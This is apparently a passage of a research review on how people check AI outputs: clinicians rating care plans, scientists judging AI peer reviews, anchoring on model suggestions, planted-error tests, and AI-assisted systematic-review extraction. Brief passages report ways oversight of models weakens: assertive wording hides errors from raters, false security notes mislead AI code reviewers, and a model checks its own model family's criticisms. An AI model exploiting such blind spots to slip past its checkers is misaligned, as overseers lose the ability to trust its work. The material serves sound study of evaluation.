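In *CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), thirty senior clinicians agreed well on some qualities of a care plan and hardly at all on others. They scored six plans for one patient with type 2 diabetes, rating each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. They did not know that four of the plans came from AI systems and two from physicians, or which were which. The reliability of a single clinician's score ranged from 0.045 for diagnosis to 0.771 for treatment with Western medicine.

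It would be easy to conclude that the clinicians couldn't judge a diagnosis. The published averages and standard deviations point to another explanation.

| | Diagnosis | Western medicine treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the plans' average scores | 3.70 to 4.33 | 1.37 to 4.07 |
| Variance between the plans' average scores | 0.05 | 1.91 |
| Average variance between clinicians rating the same plan | 0.84 | 0.56 |
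| Reliability of one clinician | 0.045 | 0.771 |
| Reliability of the average of 30 clinicians | 0.585 | 0.990 |

Clinicians rating the same plan differed only somewhat more on diagnosis than on treatment, but the differences between plans were almost 40 times as large for treatment as for diagnosis. Reliability was low for diagnosis mainly because the six diagnoses seemed about equally good.

Highly reliable scores can also be hard to explain. The chatbot Doubao received the lowest treatment score, 1.37. Two clinicians later checked the plans from Doubao and two other general chatbots against eight aspects of care. They found that Doubao dealt adequately with five and the other two chatbots with none. The original 30 clinicians did not give reasons for their scores, so nobody can tell whether they saw a serious error that outweighed Doubao's broader coverage.

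### Scientists judging reviews of papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists evaluate peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each paper had up to three of its original human reviews and three more generated with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. The scientists, who ranged from doctoral students to professors, spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They judged importance only for correct criticisms, and evidence only for criticisms that were at least slightly important.

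They also named the best and worst human review of each paper. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

In the last column, only GPT-5.2 was significantly ahead of the best human reviewer. Kim and colleagues had told the models to raise at most five issues and to leave out minor ones. The human reviewers averaged about nine points each, including small corrections that authors may find useful but that count against a reviewer here. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, because the evaluation form labelled them.

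Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness 85.8 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.28 because both accepted most criticisms. They often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong, and the differences in the "correct" column depend on those judgements. They agreed 59.9 percent of the time on whether a criticism was significant, marginal or not significant.

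### Matching the reviewer to the claim

To match scientists to papers, Kim and colleagues sent each candidate a list of ten papers and asked which ones the candidate felt qualified to judge. Judging the AI reviews often required knowledge of the field. For example, a review by GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The evaluator knew that this material stays inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to release it. Of 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, 54 concerned ignorance of a field's norms, more than any other problem.

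But a paper on magnetic resonance imaging also contains statistics and usually depends on code. One evaluator of such a paper wrote that a model's statistical objection might be right, added "I am not a statistics expert", and dismissed the point as marginal. An evaluator of a paper on genome analysis thought a model had found a real problem in the code, but the evaluator had not read all of it and couldn't be certain.

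Another evaluator judged an alleged programming error without running the code. This evaluator assumed that the authors had not made the mistake, but remarked that it would be serious if they had. Kim and colleagues list the criticism among those that evaluators marked as incorrect without a specific reason. A second evaluator of the same criticism did give a specific reason, explaining that the test needed about 3,000 runs, so a single run proved little.

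All of these evaluators had judged themselves qualified to assess the paper as a whole, but to settle these particular claims they needed statistical training or the time to run a program. The form made the problem worse because it offered only "correct" and "not correct", and the instructions were to choose "not correct" if there was even slight doubt. An evaluator who could not check a claim could say so only in an optional comment.

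The scientists praised the models most often for points about statistics and methods (45 comments), then for inspecting code (28). Some evaluators had said that they could not or did not check a claim in these same areas, so some of the praise is unverified.

Evaluators sometimes differ because they have different files, which more expertise would not resolve. In one case, a model reported that data files were missing from a paper's materials. One evaluator found them in the downloaded archive, while another had received empty files and later found the real ones online.

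### Authors as reviewers

Authors know their codebook better than anyone else, and they are usually available. They also know which answers would support their paper. Suppose one of the protest study's authors expects more protests in election years and checks 100 articles from election years and 100 from other years. If 10 articles in each group are borderline, the author might label 7 of the borderline election-year articles "protest" but only 5 of the borderline articles from other years. That adds 2 percentage points to the difference between the groups. Correcting the model's labels with this sample would carry the author's bias into the final estimate.

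Hiding the articles' dates would help, although the text often reveals the year. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis would be a safer judge of borderline articles. The authors can still write the codebook, train the reviewers and answer questions about the rules.

One of the three experts who judged cognitive distortions was a co-author of the study. The source of each label was hidden, so the co-author could not simply pick the model's label.

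Hiding the source of an output from reviewers doesn't remove biases that enter before the reviewing starts. In the diabetes study, Zhang and colleagues tested their own system, which a company had helped to develop under contract. The clinicians did not know which plan came from the system, but the researchers had chosen the single test case. The case came from the same library as 183 cases the system could consult, though it was not one of them. A case from elsewhere might have suited the system less well.

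### Reviewers who use models themselves

One evaluator in the peer-review study checked three criticisms with the coding tool Claude Code. For a fourth, the evaluator asked Claude Opus 4.6 instead of going through the code by hand, and the model confirmed the criticism. One of the four criticisms had come from Claude Opus 4.5, so a Claude model helped check a criticism that a Claude model had written.

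This evaluator disclosed the practice, and a tool that runs the code can find real errors. But if an evaluator only passes on a model's opinion, the researchers record the model's judgement as if it were a scientist's.

Undisclosed use would be worse, especially if workers copied from the model under evaluation. Suppose people agree with that model on 80 percent of labels, and a third of the workers paste in its answers. Measured agreement then rises to 87 percent (two thirds of 80 plus one third of 100), even though the model is no better. The workers who copy also agree with one another, which makes the human labels look more reliable than they are.

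Attention checks do little to catch crowd workers who use a language model to answer, because the model can follow the instruction in the check. Researchers can tell workers whether they may use models and have them label some items under supervision. If a worker's answers are much closer to a model's in unsupervised work than in the supervised session, that worker's labels are worth checking.

### One accountable expert or several reviewers

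A single named expert can apply one standard throughout and explain any label that colleagues question, but nobody can see how much the result depends on that person. If Sharma and colleagues had used only Expert 3, they would have concluded that neither label was acceptable for 45 percent of the messages, compared with less than 10 percent if they had used either of the other two experts.

A team can detect this kind of disagreement by having several reviewers work separately. The number of reviewers it needs depends on the question. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a team would have to average scores from 64 clinicians to reach a reliability of 0.75 for the diabetes diagnoses, whereas one clinician was enough for the treatments. Before hiring 64 clinicians, it would make sense to ask a more precise question or to test cases on which the diagnoses differ more.

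Models repeat each other's criticisms more than people do. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and found that two models made the same point in about 21 percent of pairs, compared with about 3 percent for two people. A set of criticisms from three models would therefore contain fewer distinct points than a set of the same size from three people.

A team can have reviewers label every item independently, then have an accountable expert decide the items on which they disagree, record a reason for each decision, and reread a random sample of the unanimous items. In the TikTok study, the expert could have found the three comments on which the specialist disagreed with a unanimous crowd only through that sample. If specialists are scarce, one can judge every item and a second can judge some of them, as in the peer-review study, where 27 of the 82 papers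 had a second evaluator.

### Choosing reviewers for a task

The evidence supports starting with the question and working out what would settle it. The arrangements in the table are a starting point.

| Task | Knowledge needed | Suitable reviewers | Independence | Training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a clear category, such as "protest" | The codebook and the language of the text | Trained students or screened crowd workers, with an expert for splits | Hide the model's label and other reviewers' labels | Practice with feedback, then a test with settled answers |
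| Judge a diagnosis or another specialist decision | Practice in making that decision | Two or more practising specialists | Hide who or what produced the output | Discuss sample cases and agree when to answer "cannot tell" |
| Check a statistical claim or code | Statistics, or the ability to run the program | A statistician or programmer from any field | Use someone who did not write the analysis | Find planted errors in a similar analysis |
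| Decide whether a criticism matters | The norms of the subfield | A researcher active in that subfield | Use someone with no stake in the paper or the system | Rate a few examples and compare reasons |
| Rate clarity or warmth | The intended reader's point of view | Members of the intended audience | Hide the source of the text | Practise using the scale, without a single right answer |

One study often needs several of these kinds of reviewer. The protest team could train students to label the articles, ask a Spanish speaker to label the Spanish ones, and have a statistician check the regression code. Every form should include the option "I can't judge this", and one person should be responsible for passing those items to someone who can judge them.

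The team could choose 60 articles for the students' qualification test, half of which report protests. The set should include hard cases such as campaign rallies, strikes and one-person vigils, because ordinary articles would not show whether a student had understood the difficult rules. An expert decides the correct answers and writes down the reasons before anyone takes the test. Students who fail can study the reasons and try again with different articles. The team can also slip a few of the original 60 into later batches to see whether any student has started applying the rules differently.

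## Controlled experiments on what reviewers miss

Even well-chosen reviewers overlook errors, and an ordinary review doesn't show how many. Researchers measure this with two kinds of experiment. In one, they give comparable groups the same items and vary only what else each group sees. In the other, they plant errors and count how many the reviewers find.

### Seeing the model's labels first

Schroeder and colleagues used 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The codebook had 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five crowd workers labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

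A control group of annotators worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw labels from GPT-4. One saw them as a list of "suggested tags", another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them as answers already highlighted on the form. The experiment was partly repeated with another model (Llama 3.1 70B) and with conversations from Boston. Including these repeats, 410 annotators produced over 7,000 annotations.

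The suggestions saved no time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quote without them, 66 seconds with highlighted answers and 78 or 79 seconds with a list. The assisted groups may have spent some of the additional time on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their answers than the control group but failed comprehension checks about as often.

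The annotators' labels also moved much closer to the model's. The majority of annotators applied 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had chosen when they saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent when they did, whether or not they knew the labels came from AI. A shift that large can change a finding. For example, the label for people who based their vaccine decision on data applied to 4 quotes in the control group and to 19 when annotators saw a list of suggestions.

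Researchers can no longer use the assisted labels to measure how good the model is, but those labels weren't necessarily worse. The study had no independent correct answers to compare them with, and someone choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that a suggestion would bring to mind.

| Label | GPT-4's F1 against unassisted labels | GPT-4's F1 against labels from people who saw its suggestions |
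|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Mistrust or scepticism | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels are the same in both columns. Only the reference labels changed, because reviewers had seen GPT-4's answers. Scoring the model against the changed labels is circular, since the score partly measures how readily reviewers accept suggestions. If they accepted every suggestion, even a very poor model would get a perfect score.

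The same problem affects the statistical corrections that rely on a checked sample. In the earlier protest example, reviewers found 14 false protests and 4 missed ones among 200 articles, which lowered the estimate from 30 to 25 percent. If the reviewers had seen the model's labels and overlooked half of these errors, they would have found 7 false protests and 2 missed ones, and the corrected estimate would have been 27.5 percent. The confidence interval would also have narrowed from about 8 points to 6, so the estimate would have looked more precise even though it was less accurate.

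Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all see the same suggestion. In the control group, only 8 percent of GPT-4's labels were applied by all five annotators, compared with 28 to 38 percent in the assisted groups. Reporting this higher agreement as a sign of reliable human labels would be misleading, because it partly reflects GPT-4's influence on the annotators.

Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task and hired crowd workers, who may be easier to sway than specialists. A field trial on a more factual task, extracting data for systematic reviews, found that people assisted by a model did no worse than people without one.

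### Anchoring, commission and omission

When an answer is a number, researchers can measure anchoring as the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the suggested answer that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (suggested answer − first answer)

Suppose a reviewer estimates from a photograph that 1,000 people attended a protest, sees a model's estimate of 2,000, and settles on 1,500. The reviewer has moved halfway to the model's estimate, so the weight given to its advice is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, reports an average weight of 0.51, with more weight on the AI's advice under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the advice is as good as the person's own estimate, but participants moved towards the advice whether it would improve their answer or make it worse.

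When people choose between categories, researchers can count how often they switch from their first answer to the model's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that counting how often the final answers match isn't enough, because people may have agreed with the model from the start.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) draw on automation research to distinguish two kinds of error that relying on a model can lead to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by accepting a crowd size of 5,000 when the article says 500. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the model did not flag, such as a second protest that it left out.

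Errors of commission can be very common, even among specialists, though two studies suggest that expertise reduces them. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors who saw a wrong AI label gave a wrong answer 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for crowd workers.

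People are unlikely to spot a model's mistake on a question they could not have answered correctly alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions that involved specialist knowledge, long documents or spotting deception. The model was right on 69 percent of the questions, and a majority of people were right on 50 percent. People were right and the model wrong on only 9 percent, so people could have corrected less than a third of the model's errors.

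Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28 to 38 percent, about the same as the model's. They gained 17 points when the model was right and 5 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions are harder to study because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. It is also easy to blame the model for them unfairly. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six omissions and one invented procedure. Six doctors edited the draft containing the invented procedure, and all but the least experienced removed it. The researchers also checked for the omitted items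 in notes the same doctors had written without AI help, and in 21 of 36 cases the doctor had left out the same item.

### The errors people catch in model output

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, planted errors in a task much like data extraction. They showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables from company reports, each with a carbon emissions figure supposedly from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The workers caught 82 percent of the errors in which the figure was garbled, for example by swapped digits, and about 77 percent of those in which it came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that they had to apply the task's rules to detect.

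Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell whether anchoring caused the 31 percent. Results for one table suggest a different cause. The AI's suggested figure was correct, but workers had to understand the rules to see why, and only 21 percent judged it correctly. Workers who simply deferred to the AI would have accepted the figure, so many probably didn't understand the rules. If so, hiding the suggestions would not have helped, but better training might have.

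Beck and colleagues also varied the working conditions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent, versus 66 percent without the requirement). If missed errors matter most, a team could let reviewers flag an item with one click and have someone else correct it. Workers who had been sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught more errors than enthusiasts did.

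Doctors can miss errors even in short messages. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The sample is small, and no comparison group wrote replies from scratch, so it isn't clear how many errors the doctors would have made on their own.

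### Answering before seeing the model's label

Reviewers can avoid anchoring on the model's label if they record their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this kind of measure, called a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they accept advice. These measures reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing people explanations of its recommendations. They helped most among people who enjoy demanding thinking, and participants tended to prefer the less effective designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people in earlier research also often found the most effective measures frustrating.

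For a validation sample, the team should keep the first answers and calculate the model's accuracy from them. The second answers are still useful for correcting the data, since the model's output may reflect something the reviewer overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* separates the two sets of answers this way but does not test whether this reduces anchoring.

### Hiding the judge's scores

Seeing an LLM judge's scores can influence human graders, so a simple precaution is to remove those scores from the file before people start. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the author graded 50 responses with the judge's scores hidden and agreed with the judge on 90 percent (kappa 0.79). All 50 came from one model under one condition, so the judge could still be less reliable elsewhere. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people who could not see the judge's scores agreed with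 it far less. The correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.58 for image generation and about 0.16 for inventing acronyms.

*RobustMAD* (2026), by contrast, rejected blind scoring as too laborious because each answer needed five related scores. It instead showed experts the judge's score and explanation for 370 answers and asked whether they agreed. To limit anchoring, it used experts who had not helped to prepare the questions. This prevents experts from defending their own earlier work, but not from anchoring on the score they are shown. An expert who would have given a 3 may well accept a 4. Blind scoring of a smaller sample, perhaps with only the overall score, would have been better evidence of the judge's accuracy.

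### Planting known errors

If reviewers have to see the model's labels, the team can plant errors to measure how many the reviewers miss. Suppose an expert has already settled the labels on 20 articles. The team gives these articles wrong labels and mixes them with 200 articles that carry the model's own labels. If reviewers catch 14 of the 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 70 percent. If they also find 10 errors among the model's labels, the best estimate is that those labels contain about 14 errors (10 divided by 0.7).

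With only 20 planted errors, the catch rate could be from 48 to 85 percent, so the estimate of real errors could range from 12 to 21. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. Using the catch rates from Beck and colleagues, a team that planted only garbled figures would estimate 12 real errors, while one that planted only rule-based errors would estimate 32. A team that can't invent realistic errors could instead estimate how many were missed by comparing two reviewers' lists.

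Beck and colleagues found no sign that planted errors keep reviewers alert. They made the first three suggestions all wrong for half of the workers, who then did no better on the remaining seven tables than workers who had started with three correct suggestions. Nobody told these workers about the errors, though, and feedback on what they had missed might have worked better.

### What the remedies cost in time

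In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) asked two annotators to check a model's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities in 40 short Polish texts. They then had the annotators label texts without seeing the model's answers. This took about 50 percent longer, and agreement fell only slightly, so the team had the annotators go back to checking the model's labels for another 160 texts.

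The small drop in agreement suggests that anchoring was weak here, although the evidence comes from only two people. Higher agreement is still a poor reason to choose assisted review, because anchoring raises agreement.

Schroeder and colleagues found that assisted review was slower, and the form probably explains part of the difference. Langner's annotators started with a completed form and changed the answers they disagreed with. In the Schroeder experiment, annotators also worked faster with highlighted answers than with a list they had to read and then copy into the form.

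Assisted review saves little time on a validation sample. At 54 seconds each, 200 articles take three hours to label blind. If blind labelling takes 50 percent longer than assisted review, assisted review would take two hours, and the team would save one hour but lose a trustworthy accuracy score. Planting 20 errors adds less than 20 minutes of reviewing, plus the time needed to prepare them. Assisted review makes more sense for correcting thousands of labels, where it saves more time and nobody uses the result to score the model.

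### Confident wording and perceived accuracy

Both the content and the wording of a model's answer can influence reviewers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers in a more or less assertive style, and crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. This was an important early result because developers were training models on the same kind of human rating.

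Later work supports the concern less directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, but notes that none of the clinical studies it found had tested this. *Rating the Pitch* varied what participants were told about a model before they used it, rather than the style of its answers, and reports that their ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance.

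An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Liu and Gao cite some experiments in which explanations increased overreliance and others in which explanations reduced it by making the answer much easier to check than to work out alone. The protest team could therefore ask the model to quote the sentence that reports the protest rather than write a paragraph of reasoning, because a reviewer can find the quoted sentence in the article.

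### Planted errors in scientific papers

Medical journals tested reviewers with planted errors long before large language models existed. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn sent a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses to 420 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, and 16 percent found none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many they found. Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of about 2.6 errors in the first paper, and training only slightly improved their results on the later ones.

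Researchers now run similar tests on AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted them in recent astrophysics and machine learning papers. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tested a GPT-5-based checker on machine learning papers.

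| Test | Planted errors | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 in 10 papers | 30 to 71 per system, 93 by all systems together | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 in 30 papers | 1 to 81 percent, depending on the system and field | Under 10 percent of comments for most systems |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 in 5 papers | 60 percent | 17 percent of comments, in a separate set of papers |

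These rates are much better than those of the *BMJ* reviewers, but the comparison isn't fair because the journal reviewers were writing general assessments of a paper and might have left out flaws they had noticed. AI systems also do poorly at that task. In *ProReviewer* (2026), systems wrote general reviews of 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system mentioned the error in 27 percent of cases. Its working notes included some of the errors that its final reviews left out.

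The wording of the request can greatly affect how many errors a model catches. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the coding tool Claude Code with a one-sentence request for a referee report and again with detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the share of errors it caught rose from 29 to 61 percent. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers, which it had not done with the short request. It did not look up the cited papers in either case, although it could have, and errors in how a paper described its sources were among the hardest to catch.

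Litvak's detection rates also depend on how hard he made the errors to detect. Models caught his first set too easily, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting information from the papers. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, he removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. No system asked whether the authors had left out inconvenient results, as a careful reader would have.

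Together, the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, but they all missed the other 7. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Because the systems tend to miss the same errors, adding another similar model is unlikely to help much, and running the same model three times found no new errors.

### Using AI reviewers to help people

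The most successful system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5, made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments probably identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them. At five minutes per comment, a person would need more than four hours to check GPT-5.5's comments on one paper. The eleven systems together made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Without a false-alarm rate, there is no way to tell how much of this checking would be worthwhile.

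Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running the systems on papers without planted errors. Comments on mathematics were the least reliable. A panel of models and automated checks judged 30 percent of the mathematical comments on the astrophysics papers and 67 percent of those on the machine learning papers clearly false, compared with 3 percent of general comments. Someone who can work through the equation therefore needs to check any mathematical objection a model raises.

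In their study, Bianchi and colleagues themselves confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 comments (83 percent). They judged each problem after the checker had pointed it out (assisted review), so anchoring may have raised the confirmation rate.

False reassurance can also mislead AI reviewers. Liu and Gao gave models computer code with false notes about its security. The models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 points when a note described a safety check that wasn't there. Accuracy never fell significantly when a check was wrongly described as missing, because the models looked for the check and found it. A team that uses one model to check another's work should therefore leave out any statement that the work has already passed a check.

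None of these benchmarks measured how many planted errors people catch when they can see an AI reviewer's comments. The anchoring experiments suggest that people should read the paper and write down their own concerns before seeing the AI's comments, because a long list of comments may draw attention away from anything it leaves out. They could use a checklist of what a paper of that kind should contain, such as every measure collected, the reasons for excluding participants and the formula for the main outcome. Then they can check each of the model's comments against the paper, the data or the code.

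## Human checking in systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers every study that meets stated criteria and combines the results. One overlooked trial or miscopied number can change the conclusion, so reviewers had formal rules for checking one another's work long before language models existed. Researchers can therefore compare the combination of a model and a human checker with an established human procedure, in real projects with trained staff.

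### Where a model can replace one of two reviewers

Four steps of a review depend on judgement.

| Step | What reviewers decide | Usual human check |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract screening | Which search results might be relevant? | Two people screen independently |
| Full-text selection | Which of those studies meet every criterion? | Two people read independently |
| Data extraction | What numbers and details does each study report? | Two people extract independently, or one extracts and another verifies |
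| Risk-of-bias judgement | How far could a study's flaws have distorted its result? | Two people judge and settle their differences |

Cochrane, an international network that sets standards for health reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently and considers this highly desirable for other data. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) gives error rates from earlier studies: 34 to 36 percent when one person extracted the data, 16 to 24 percent when a second person checked the entries, and 14 to 16 percent when two people extracted independently.

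A model can extract the data first, and a person can then verify them. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one person and a model extract separately and a second person settle the differences. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people finished extracting before they looked at Claude's output. That order protects them from anchoring on the model's answers but saves no extraction work. Cochrane and its partners hold researchers responsible for the final result whichever arrangement they choose.

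### A field trial in six live reviews

The largest of these comparisons, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), took place within six ongoing reviews on topics from bereavement care to hospital infections. It covered 63 studies and 9,341 data elements, which are single items such as the number of women in a treatment group.

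In the human-only arm, one person extracted the data and another checked it. In the AI-assisted arm, Claude extracted the data and a person checked it. Adjudicators compared the two versions without knowing which arm each came from. When the versions differed, they opened the article, decided which was wrong and rated how serious the error was. An error was major if it could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected.

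| | Claude, then a human checker | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed items | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Values in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated values | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The median saving was 41 minutes, but results varied widely between reviews. For a review of tobacco prevention, Gartlehner gives median times of 113 minutes without Claude and 45 with it. For a review of nerve blocks after surgery, the AI-assisted method was slower, at 85 minutes compared with 60.

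The two-point advantage in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The published 95 percent intervals (90.4 to 91.6 percent and 88.3 to 89.6 percent) are as narrow as if all 9,341 elements were independent, but the elements came from only 63 studies, about 148 from each. Even a modest correlation within studies (ρ = 0.05) would produce a design effect of about 8 and increase the margin of error from 0.6 to 1.7 points either way.

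Error rates also varied more by topic than by method. In Gartlehner's 2024 talk of the same title, which covers the first two reviews, they were 5.5 and 13.6 percent with AI assistance and 6.5 and 15.4 percent with humans alone. The safest reading is that the two methods were about equally accurate.

The two arms gave different answers for 22.8 percent of the elements, but their error rates add up to only 20 percent, so for at least 260 elements the answers differed and neither was wrong. Vague definitions caused some of these differences. For example, one team extracted results for everyone assigned to a treatment, while the other included only patients who followed the trial's plan.

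### Why missed items dominate the errors

Missed items made up about 60 percent of the errors in both arms. A checker can check an entry such as "42 women" by looking for that number in the article, but confirming a blank means searching the whole paper, including its tables and supplements.

Models also tend to leave out information. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025), three models extracted data from 58 trials. Their extractions were usually correct but omitted important information. Prompts written for each medical topic raised recall by up to 15 percent. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025), 45.7 percent of extractions by the research tool Elicit were incomplete, and 4.3 percent deviated from the human version.

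Gartlehner and colleagues probably undercounted missed items, because their adjudicators opened an article only when the two arms differed. If both arms missed the same item, the matching blanks counted as correct.

The published precision for the AI-assisted arm, 99.2 percent, is higher than the share of entered values that were right, since misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated values alone made up 3.3 percent of all elements. The researchers seem to have counted most wrong values as failures to find the right one, which lowers recall instead of precision.

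Newer systems may omit less. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a review system built on gpt-6-luna against expert data on disease models. The system's recall was 0.84 and its precision 0.74, so its differences from the expert data were more often extra values than missing ones.

### What the checker contributed

Both arms of the Gartlehner trial ended with a human check, so the trial compares Claude with a person as the first extractor. It gives no accuracy figure for Claude's output before the check, so the share of its errors that the checkers removed is unknown. To reach the final accuracy of 91 percent, they would have had to remove almost two thirds of the errors if Claude had been right on 75 percent of the elements, but only a tenth if it had been right on 90 percent.

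An earlier test of Claude alone, which Gartlehner also describes, can't fill the gap because it used only ten clearly written drug trials. Claude was right on 96.3 percent of 160 elements. The test did suggest that running the model twice and comparing the answers could help find errors. When the researchers repeated the test four weeks later, the error rate was similar, but only one error was on an element Claude had also got wrong the first time, so a comparison would have exposed nearly all the errors.

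*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a similar trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has no results yet. Two teams will each extract 70 elements from 100 trials in children. The researchers also plan to examine the model's output before the human check and ask the model to find its own errors.

Even this design would miss most of the checker's corrections, because the researchers will examine Claude's unchecked output only where the two teams' final versions differ. If the checker corrects one of Claude's errors, those versions will usually match. The researchers could avoid this problem by comparing Claude's output with the final data for a random sample of elements, including those on which the teams agree.

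### Pairing two models

A team could run two models and have a person check only the fields where they disagree. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. Both models were fully correct in 315 fields (82 percent). According to the abstract, at least one was fully correct in 365 fields (95 percent), but the detailed counts add up to 339 (88 percent).

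The models gave the same correct or partly correct answer in 342 fields, and 27 of these answers were incomplete. Someone who checked only the fields where the models disagreed would have checked at most 42 fields and missed at least 27 incomplete answers. In another 15 fields, both models were wrong.

Helms Andersen and colleagues found that the errors of Elicit and GPT-4o overlapped less. At least one tool made an error in 20 extractions, but both erred in only four. Vivekanantha and colleagues found faults in 69 fields for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both models were at fault in 45 of them. Their stricter scoring may explain part of the difference. They marked a count without its percentage as incomplete, and two models can easily break the same rule. The grader also knew which answers came from the models.

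Performance also depends on which data the team asks for. Elicit and GPT-4o found almost all the details of study design and participants, but only 77 and 80 percent of the outcome data specific to each review, which usually determine its conclusion.

### Checking the records a model rejects

If a model keeps an irrelevant record at the screening stage, someone will discard it after reading the full text, but a wrongly rejected record never reaches that check.

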